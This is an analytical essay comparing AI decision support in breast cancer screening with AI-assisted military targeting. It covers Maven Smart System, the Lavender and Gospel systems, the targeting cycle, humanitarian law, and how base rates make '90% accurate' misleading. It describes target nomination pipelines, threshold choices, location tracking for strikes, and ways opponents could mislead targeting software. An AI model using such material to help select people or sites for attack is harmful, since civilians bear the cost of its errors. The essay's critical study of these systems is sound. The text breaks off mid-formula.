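# AI decision support in medicine and in wartime targeting: how far the systems can be trusted

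## What decision support means in a hospital and in a war

A decision support system is software that processes data and gives a person an analysis, a ranking or a recommendation, but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems in diagnosis, triage and treatment, under the name clinical decision support. Armed forces use them for many jobs, from planning aircraft repairs to proposing what to bomb. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support in general back to the 1970s, and *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates its first clinical use to the 1980s. The early systems followed rules written by people, so the same input always gave the same output. Many newer ones use machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from large sets of examples,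 and it is often hard to say why they give the answers they do.

In a breast screening programme, for example, a radiologist may read scans that software has already checked. On one image, the software has marked a small dense patch that resembles the cancers in its training examples. The radiologist looks at the patch, compares it with any earlier scans of the woman, and either dismisses it or calls her back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for laboratory testing.

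Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an attack using technology that armies already have, describes a military watching a town across the border. Its algorithms scan satellite images for changes, and in one month they flag twelve sites as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A targeting officer who sees that flag can ask for more surveillance, drop the site, or put it forward for attack. The last option is called target nomination, which means proposing a person, object or place as a target before anyone has approved it.

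### Advising and attacking

An autonomous weapon system, unlike a decision support system, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once it is activated. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish the two by whether the system executes a decision or informs one. People who field an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms, for instance about the types of target it may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it meets. With decision support, a person makes the decision in each particular case. Some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons, so the use of AI is not what separates the two kinds of system.

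The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support matters because their errors cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguards for autonomous weapons are therefore limits on area, duration and type of target, plus a way to switch the weapon off. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun emphasize whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

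In practice, the line between decision support and an autonomous weapon can shift. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires by itself. Even without a change of mode, speed can leave an operator with no time to do anything but approve every recommendation. The operator is then in charge of what Blanchard and Bruun call a de facto autonomous weapon. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to assume all is well when it wrongly gives no warning, also tends to reduce the operator's control.

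During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted at the head of a paper on these systems from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The pace of that war makes the promise somewhat harder to keep. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, gives 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that mentions 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Many teams work at once, and staffs prepare some targets long before a war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on one building, but it gives an idea of the pressure on the people who are meant to decide. The vocabulary is also unsettled.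 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a defence department that is pushing AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Decision support systems also differ in how far they go towards a decision. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish describing (collecting and presenting data), predicting, and prescribing a course of action, and one system may do all three. Medical systems vary in the same way. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians worked through simulated emergencies without AI, with AI that pulled the information together, and with AI that also recommended what to do. They ranked both kinds of AI help as more effective than none. One emergency physician found even a wrong recommendation useful because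 it "forces me to stop and think". The rankings measure how helpful the clinicians found the display, not whether their decisions improved. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases it appears to weaken it.

### The two paths

The targeting cycle is the military sequence of finding, checking, approving and striking a target, then assessing the result. Doctrines divide it differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several versions into four phases. The table lists these phases beside the nearest steps in medical care.

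| Phase | In war | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Commanders decide what the attacks should achieve | Doctor and patient settle what care is for: cure, relief, early detection |
| Identification | Staff find possible targets, check them, list them and choose a weapon | History, examination, scans and tests lead to a diagnosis and a proposed treatment |
| Execution | Forces locate the target and attack it | The patient agrees, and the team operates or gives the drug |
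| Assessment | Analysts judge whether the attack worked | Follow-up shows whether the patient got better |

In the US Army's version, the commander gives final approval and decides how much risk is acceptable, according to the summary in Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) set out the joint targeting cycle for all the services, and the defence department approved a new version in April 2026. Amoussou (2026) writes in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the new version opens the way to more AI in designating targets, based on Bloomberg's reading of internal documents.

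Militaries can use software in any phase of targeting, though they use it more in some phases than in others. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in setting goals more an aspiration than a reality so far. Militaries reportedly already use it to nominate and rank targets. In the execution phase, an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a person on a target list arrives at a given place. The US military's main platform of this kind, the Maven Smart System, supports both targeting and planning.

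The table fits a screening programme better than an ordinary visit to the doctor. In an ordinary visit, the patient brings in a problem, such as a lump, whereas a screening programme, like a targeting staff with satellite images, searches many unremarkable cases for the few that matter. Clinical decision support already has a place in screening. *The Value of Clinical Decision Support in Healthcare* reviews algorithms for the early detection of lung, colorectal and liver cancer, among other diseases. The bottom row fits less well than it seems to. In the SIPRI model, military assessment measures how effective the attack was, and a bomb that completely destroys the wrong building can still count as effective.

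### False alarms, misses and the law

A false alarm is a flag on something the system is not looking for, and a miss is a real case it leaves unflagged. In breast screening, a false alarm means a second visit, some anxious days and sometimes an unnecessary biopsy. If the biopsy result is also wrong, the woman is treated for a disease she does not have. A miss lets a cancer grow until the next scan, or until she feels it herself and treatment is harder. Either mistake harms the same woman, so it makes sense to ask her how she would weigh one against the other.

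In targeting, the harms of false alarms and misses fall on different people. If nobody catches a false alarm, the attack hits a building with no military use and whoever is inside. A miss leaves an enemy depot or rocket launcher standing, which endangers the attacker's own soldiers or the civilians within range. The side that decides how suspicious a site must look before the software flags it has every reason to consider the harm from misses, but only law, conscience and politics make it consider the harm from false alarms.

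The meaning of a miss also depends on what the software is searching for. Blanchard and Bruun note that some proposed tools would improve estimates of the civilian harm an attack will cause. If such a tool looks for civilians, the lethal error is a miss, such as a family it failed to find.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs these choices whatever software contributed to them, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI make clear (the ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross). Three of its rules matter most here:

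- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attackers should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that they anticipate.
- Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one, and to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

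The duty of precaution comes closest to the role of a biopsy in medicine, because it calls for a further check between suspicion and irreversible action. Distinction has no equally close medical equivalent. Whether tissue is cancerous depends on the tissue itself, whereas a building ordinarily becomes a military objective through its use. In discussing technology companies, the ICRC says that the property must make an effective contribution to military action and that its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The officer therefore cannot tell from the trucks alone whether the community centre is a military objective. They could be carrying rockets or flour, and the building's status could change by next week. Human beings remain legally responsible throughout, though it is harder to determine which ones.

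### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between medical and military decision support began as advice to hospitals, because American healthcare had been slow to adopt such systems. In *Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare*, Wu, Davis and Bell (2012) looked for lessons in fields that had used them for longer. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history of defence work, and at the University of California, Los Angeles, and they knew of no earlier work that explained how and why such lessons might transfer. They searched five databases, including a collection of unclassified defence reports, and kept 27 of the 890 results. Nine of those were about defence, two about business, one about law and fifteen about decision science in general.

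They then paired clinical decisions with military ones. They compared emergency triage to the work of an air force command centre that must choose which ground troops get air support first. They compared adjusting a ventilator as a patient's breathing changes to disarming roadside bombs, whose design changes within weeks, and the choice of chemotherapy after weighing its side effects to an air attack near a population centre. Drawing on the military and other literature, they advised that systems should show the whole situation, make the reasoning visible, offer several scenarios, and avoid a single recommendation about the final choice. The last piece of advice is hard to reconcile with a review of clinical trials they also cite, which had linked success to giving recommendations rather than assessments. They do not resolve the difference.

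This is weak evidence for claims about targeting. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate whether any of the systems worked; they took a system's appearance in a review article as evidence of its quality. They also added "commander" to their search of the defence database to exclude low-level tactical decisions, which they thought too unlike a physician's. The decisions of an officer who checks one flagged building after another may be more like those they excluded than those they studied.

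Writers on military AI now borrow from medicine in turn. Blanchard and Bruun worry that if diplomats discuss military decision support only in forums on autonomous weapons, they will miss what healthcare and other safety-critical fields have learned about governing AI. Medicine is also a practical place to look for evidence, because medical researchers routinely run trials and often make the results public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of future US officers and members of the public, notes how little behavioural research exists on automation bias in military settings.

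Medical and military decision support can be compared because the two jobs have the same structure. In both, software combines incomplete and uncertain data from many sources for the person responsible for what happens next, often under time pressure and with lives at stake. Physicians and commanders are prone to the same biases, such as fixing on a first impression and then noticing only what confirms it. They can trust a machine too much, or show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice when it is right. The official position on the software's role is also the same in both fields. Sutton and colleagues write of systems that augment clinicians, and *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, insists that AI in targeting must be a tool and not a substitute.

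Wood and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about "AI" in one setting from "AI" in another, and want people to judge particular systems in particular jobs. Two Israeli military systems show why. Gospel locates and evaluates buildings, tunnels and other structures, using drone footage, intercepted messages and surveillance data. Lavender gives each person a risk score based on phone calls, message records, social media links and changes of address. A good record in reading mammograms is at most some evidence about software that recognises objects in images, and almost none about whether frequent changes of address mark out a fighter. Their advice is sound but incomplete, as they acknowledge. For reasons of length, they set aside the circumstances in which a system operates, which usually matter more than the system does, as with the Patriot, which is the same machine in both of its modes.

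One difference that engineering cannot remove, even between well-matched medical and military systems, is their purpose. Treatment is meant to help the patient, while an attack is meant to harm its target. The contrast is not total, because screening programmes accept some harm to healthy people to help those who are ill, and military software can help protect civilians. But a doctor who learns that a flag was false no longer has a reason to operate, whereas an army under fire may be tempted to look for another reason to attack.

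Medicine and wartime targeting also differ in consent. The woman at the screening clinic agreed to the scan. She can refuse the biopsy, ask for a second opinion, or point out that the scar on her left side is from an old operation. This protects her rights and also corrects errors, because she knows things that are not in her file. People inside a flagged building usually do not know that there is a file, and they cannot tell anyone that the trucks belong to a bakery.

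In war, decision support also has to deal with an opponent who may try to mislead it. Wu and colleagues cite the patient who cannot describe her symptoms and the enemy whose plans are unknown as two examples of imperfect information, but the patient is not trying to mislead anyone. Bomb-makers change their designs because the other side has learned to disarm the old ones, while failing lungs do not adapt in this way. The ICRC warns that opponents may tamper with a system's data or exploit its weaknesses. They may not even need access to the system. An army that suspects its enemy's software of looking for unmarked trucks can paint a baker's name on its own trucks, or send empty ones to a community centre across town.

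## How data become a diagnosis or a target recommendation

The information on a decision support system's screen comes from three sources. Sensors measure some of it, such as the brightness of a patch on an X-ray. A model or a person infers some of it, such as the label "truck" for a shape in drone video. The rest comes from existing records, such as a map that marks a building as a community centre. All three can look equally reliable on the screen, but they go wrong in different ways. For example, if an army truck has a baker's name painted on it, the camera still records the truck accurately, but a model or a person may wrongly infer that it is civilian.

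### From mammogram to biopsy

The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical makes Transpara, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024, and the public file, FDA (2024), includes the maker's account of how the software works and how it performed in tests.

The input is four X-ray images, two of each breast, taken from above and at an angle from the side. Each point in an image measures how much of the X-ray beam passed through the tissue there. A neural network, a type of machine-learning model, then searches the images for specks of calcium and for soft-tissue changes such as masses and distortions. The network learned what looks suspicious from examples rather than from rules written by people. Version 1.7 learned from more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000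 cancers confirmed by biopsy, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

The software gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* explains that the software then takes the highest region score from the four images and looks up the matching exam score, from 1 to 10, in the company's own table. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) write in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* that the company has calibrated this scale so that roughly a tenth of exams receive each score. A 10 means that an exam looks more suspicious than about nine in ten others, not that the woman probably has cancer.

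A threshold is the score that triggers an action, such as flagging an exam. In ScreenPoint's tests on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, the most sensitive threshold caught 97.4% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and left 70% of the cancer-free exams unflagged (its specificity). With the same images and model, the strictest threshold raised specificity to 97% but caught only 80.8% of the cancers.

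Hospitals make a similar choice about what a score should trigger. At Linköping University Hospital in Sweden, two radiologists read the exams that score 8 or more, about 30% of the total, and one reads the rest. A Swedish trial of the same software used a second reader only for exams that scored 10. Lyth and colleagues report that the trial cut the reading workload by almost half and left the recall rate unchanged.

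The radiologist may look at the marks and scores before, during or after interpreting the images. ScreenPoint leaves the design of the display to other companies. Under the clearance, doctors should not base decisions about a patient's care on Transpara alone. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* describes the routine at one Swedish hospital group. Two radiologists judge each exam independently, and two radiologists then reassess the suspicious ones. The women they select come back for more X-rays, an ultrasound scan and a needle biopsy, and the diagnosis is based on what the laboratory finds in the tissue.

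### From sensor feed to strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI, because its cameras recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main contractor. The project grew into a platform called Maven Smart System. The fullest public description, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, draws on official demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so much of its information comes from people who built or use the system.

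The table follows a target through the process and sorts what each step adds.

| Step | Measured | Inferred | Looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds | Light, radar echoes, radio signals | Conclusions in intelligence reports | Maps and stored documents |
| Detection | Nothing new | What an object is: a truck, a tank, a building | Nothing new |
| Fusion | Place and time of each detection | That several signs concern the same thing | Target records, no-strike lists |
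| Nomination | Nothing new | That the object is a military objective, and how much it matters | The commander's priorities |
| Weapon matching | Positions and fuel of the attacker's own forces | What a weapon will do to the target and its surroundings | Weapon stocks and characteristics |
| Approval | Nothing new | That the attack is lawful and worth its risks | Rules and guidance |
| Damage assessment | New images of the site | Whether the attack achieved its purpose | Earlier images |

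In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The kinds of data CSIS lists include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Unlike a radar echo, a document holds somebody's conclusion, which may rest on older documents.

Computer vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts check the labels. In 2024, a general quoted by AFCEA, a military technology association, said that the XVIII Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, has people stand over its analysts as the system labels an object "This is a tank". The corps also retests its algorithms every 90 days. Up to this point, Maven and Transpara work in much the same way, with a model trained on images marking a new image and a specialist looking at the mark.

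Medical and targeting systems differ at fusion, the stage that combines data from different sources. Maven puts the detections and other data on one map, a job that used to involve separate systems and printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first directed the project, has said that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it. This stage also combines new detections with stored records. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, describes a Central Command database of thousands of potential targets, kept with "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

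In *Beyond Targeting* (CSET, 2026), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides that come to differ between headquarters. A planner with an old copy can send aircraft to a place that colleagues have already moved to the no-strike list. A single shared record would prevent that mistake, but a wrong entry in it would reach everyone at once.

Next, staff narrow the potential targets to the lawful ones and rank them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists this filtering as a step in Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Probasco deliberately omits operational detail, and the public cannot tell how much of the legal filtering the software does.

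To choose a weapon, a user in the Pentagon's demonstrations selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Much of this is arithmetic using data about the attacker's own forces. Deciding which bomb suits a particular building takes more judgement, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do it reliably without experienced planners.

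Once a person approves an artillery attack, Maven can pass the order directly to the system that controls the army's guns. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. After the attack, users watch the site through the same kinds of sensor that found it and store their assessment of the damage.

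### Observing a condition and inferring a status

A mammogram shows how tissue blocks X-rays. Transpara has to infer from this whether the tissue is cancerous, just as Maven's detectors have to infer what drone video shows. But whatever makes the tissue malignant or harmless lies inside the area Transpara marks, where a biopsy needle can reach it. Biopsies also confirmed the cancers in the training data. The score therefore amounts to a forecast of what a pathologist would find in the marked tissue.

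The chain is longer for the disused community centre in Airwars' fictional account. A satellite measures reflected light. A detector infers that an object is a truck, which is much the same kind of inference as identifying a mass on a mammogram, and a sharper image can confirm it. Inferring a weapons store from trucks at an empty building is different in kind because it concerns what people are doing indoors. Classifying the weapons store as a military objective takes another step. That status depends on the building's contribution to military action and the advantage of destroying it, neither of which a sensor records. Analysts infer both from who comes and goes, whose phones are active nearby, and what is on file.

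Recognising an object does more to establish its military status for some targets than for others. A tank is military whatever its crew is doing, so recognising it is most of what is needed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives White House figures for the 2026 war that include 1,500 air defence targets, more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 targets in the "industrial base". Many air defence sites have launchers or radars that a trained model could plausibly recognise. But a command post may be an ordinary office that counts as a target because of the job its occupants do, and a factory counts because of what it makes and for whom. A good record at spotting tanks is therefore weak evidence that a system can identify either, and weaker still that it can classify people, whom Israel's Lavender scores on their contacts and habits.

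Old records matter most when the image shows little. If a building has a plain roof and no visible weapons, a stored entry may be the main evidence of what goes on inside, and that entry may be out of date. Out-of-date intelligence was reportedly to blame when US forces struck an Iranian school beside a Revolutionary Guard base on the first day of the war. Transpara 2.1.0 also uses old records when it compares a new exam with earlier ones, but only to adjust a mark on the new image.

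The kind of inference also affects how a person can check it. A radiologist who doubts a mark can look at that patch of the image and judge it by eye. An officer reviewing a target nomination can confirm on the screen that the building exists and that trucks are parked outside, but to check whether it is a weapons store, the officer has to go back to the reports behind the entry or request new surveillance and wait.

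### From a poor first test to a program of record

The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven Smart System in August 2020, in a test that "did not go especially well", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. In the best-known measure of its effect, Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

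The result comes from exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. It concerns efficiency, which is also how the corps' commander judged progress, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell. The figure of 20 people covers only the cell, not the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped build the software. The comparison is strong evidence that Maven removes a great deal of clerical work, but it does not show whether the targets were the right ones.

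Probasco writes that Army leaders aim to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Radiologists at Linköping read about 29 women's exams an hour, or one every two minutes, so the pace is not absurd by medical standards, although a radiologist's suspicion leads only to a second look.

The war with Iran was Maven's largest test. CSIS credits the system with helping US forces reach a total of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, ten times what had been possible without it. On 8 April, the White House put the total for the whole air campaign at 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later told a conference that the operation had "leveraged" Maven to carry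 out these strikes. He repeated the 13,000 figure in September.

"Leveraged" is loose enough to cover both a launcher that the software spotted that morning and a bunker that had been in the files for ten years and that a planner merely opened in Maven. In March, Reuters more carefully described Maven as the military's primary AI operating system and mentioned thousands of strikes on Iran, without saying how many Maven had supported. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the conflict, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and other media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

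Nine days into the war, on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven Smart System a program of record. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains that this gives the system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year plan. Feinberg set the end of September as the deadline and moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had produced the computer vision models, to Stanley's office.

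The number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and one for command and control are "fundamentally different things", and wondered which of them Maven would become. Ukraine built its Delta system mainly for sharing information, so that its units could see the positions of friendly and enemy forces on one map. Soldiers can use such a map to choose targets, but it shows only where things are, while a ranked list also recommends what to hit.

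### The case for speed, and for other uses

Admiral Cooper, who promised that humans would make the final decisions, said in the same statement that advanced AI can finish in seconds work that once took hours or days. The military wants this speed partly because targets move and priorities change. Under US doctrine, planning for a day of air attacks begins 72 hours ahead, so a bomb falls three or four days after the commander gives guidance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that this delay frustrated General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003, when he wanted to bring forward a couple of dozen targets already on file.

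Speed can also improve accuracy, because a faster staff works from more recent information. Stanley adds that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour or judgement, but the figures it gives in support cover speed and staffing, not errors. Whether accuracy improves depends largely on how staffs use the hours they save. They could spend them on checking, and Cukor's 97% means there are many hours to save. The tenfold rise on the first day in Iran suggests that much of the gain went into hitting more targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, list pressure to cut the time and people behind each decision among the risks.

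They mainly argue that the military should use such software for much more than targeting. Faster targeting means that guns run out of shells sooner, yet army units still report their stocks in a format known for gaps and inaccuracies. A system with data on planned targets, stocks, trucks and road conditions could keep a draft resupply order ready at all times. They also propose using the software for the daily schedule of air missions, which must match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and often a tanker for refuelling. Parcel companies such as FedEx solve similar problems every day.

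The obstacle they see is missing data about the military's own side. Software might find two suitable jets and two free pilots for a mission, but whether those pilots are qualified to fire the missile may be recorded only in the squadron's files. This information is much easier to get than information about what goes on inside a building in another country. An army can count its own shells and telephone its own squadrons, and when a delivery goes wrong, the receiving unit will complain. The air schedule depends on both kinds of information because it starts from a target list, and better scheduling doesn't make that list more accurate.

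*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses Maven to support logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley told the September conference that the department is "really good" at tactical uses, but that its weak point is connecting its supply data all the way back to the factories.

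## What an error rate means for a patient list and a target list

When true cases are rare, as cancers are in a screening programme or fighters are in a city, software can be right about nearly everyone it examines and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) and specificity (the share of non-cases left unflagged) describe the software. A person looking at a flag wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It also depends on the base rate, the share of true cases in the population examined, which doctors call prevalence. True cases that the system flags make up sensitivity × base rate of the whole population. Non-cases make up 1 − base rate, and the system wrongly flags 1 − specificity of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

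PPV = (sens × base) / (sens × base + (1 − spec) × (1 − base))

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose 6 of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. It flags about 5 of the 6 cancers. It also flags 10% of the 994 healthy women, or about 99. Of the roughly 105 women flagged, about 5 have cancer, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 5%.

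The same software is right about 900 of the 1,000 women, so its maker could truthfully call it 90% accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 994 of them but would miss all six cancers.

A PPV of 5% is tolerable here because flagged women have further tests before anyone treats them. A flag raises the probability that a woman has cancer from 0.6% to 5%, and it picks out 105 women for tests that would be too expensive and unpleasant to give to all 1,000. Those tests provide evidence the software didn't have, above all the cells removed in a biopsy. If they miss none of the cancers and wrongly confirm one in a hundred of the false alarms, the treatment list will have about five women with cancer and one without. No hospital would operate on every flagged woman, because 99 healthy women would have surgery so that five with cancer could.

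### The Lavender case

Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people, produced the best-known list of people that reportedly led to attacks after very little further testing. Most of what the public knows about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call that quotes six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, the army used to reserve attacks on people in their homes for senior militants. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was home. This was manageable for a few dozen people. After the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240, the army decided to extend these attacks to every member of the military wing. It did not know who the junior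 members were, because it had never routinely tracked them.

Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for the same characteristics among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. People above a chosen rating became potential targets. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and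 felt that he had "zero added value as a human". The army then used the tracking system "Where's Daddy?" to learn when the man was at home. Two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target.

The people Lavender wrongly flagged included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who had the same name and nickname as a militant. B. said that most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

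B. nonetheless defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people. His argument should be tested against error rates, but nobody has published the rate for the slower process that Lavender replaced. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that there is no intrinsic reason for software to produce more false alarms than people do. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration and does not assume that the army used the systems that way.

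The Israeli military rejects the account. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says that analysts must examine each target independently and that the database is not a list of people the army may attack.

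Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave in 2023. According to +972 Magazine, he described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Such a tool makes predictions in the ordinary sense. But he also insisted that people make the decisions, and the lecture doesn't show how much checking took place in Gaza months later.

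In December 2024 the NZ Herald carried a Washington Post investigation that drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to support a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the investigation in a footnote that calls the reports of decisions within seconds likely incorrect. The footnote emphasizes Israel's rules of engagement (the directives on when and against whom soldiers may use force) and how much confidence commanders had decided was enough.

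The footnote is right about the rules, since people chose the threshold, the number of sources and the permitted civilian deaths. It is less convincing about the 20-second check. The Post also reports that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. Both accounts could be true if practice varied between units and from week to week. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine also disagree about the dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, which is about when the army approved the lists. Another said everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems some weeks later. The number of people who died after a 20-second check is therefore unknown.

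### Two readings of "90% accurate"

The sample came from people Lavender had already flagged, so the reported 10% is the share of flagged people who were flagged by mistake, which makes the positive predictive value (PPV) 90%. If the same share held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there.

Many people who hear "90% accurate" will instead assume that the system wrongly flags 10% of the people who are not fighters. That is a specificity of 90%, and it leads to a very different list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30,000 of 500,000 men are fighters. With a sensitivity of 90%, the software flags 27,000 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 470,000 men, which is 47,000. The PPV is 27,000 out of 74,000, or about 36%, so nearly two in three of the men on the list are not fighters. To reach a PPV of 90% in this population, the software could wrongly flag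 only 3,000 men, which requires a specificity of about 99.4%.

The magazine's description of the sample supports the reading in which 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, but the two readings are easy to confuse. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the share of non-targets whom a system flags, and a few pages later uses the same phrase to mean that two of every ten people flagged are non-targets.

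Even the 3,700 is rough, and it depends more on what the checkers counted as correct than on sampling error. With a random sample of 300 people, for example, sampling error alone would probably put the true figure within three or four percentage points of 90%. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk or a policeman could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged rescue worker as a correct identification.

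The threshold also moved after the test. B. said that the number of names changed all the time with "where you set the bar", and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative added civil defence staff and police. The figure of 37,000 is the peak, so multiplying it by 10% may apply the error rate of a shorter, more accurate list to a longer one. In an example invented by Wolf, a person who shows every suspicious feature is a fighter with 99% probability, but only half of all fighters show every feature. Relaxing the requirement to 90% of the features flags more fighters but also more civilians.

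The figure of 3,700 also does not measure deaths. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and when it bombed the home of a correctly identified man, his family died with him.

### How sure is sure enough

Doctors have a formula for how likely a disease must be before they should treat it. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived thresholds of this kind from the benefits and risks of tests and treatments. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill. Treatment brings a benefit if she is ill and a harm if she is not. The expected benefit is p × benefit, the expected harm is (1 − p) × harm, and treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

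p > harm / (harm + benefit)

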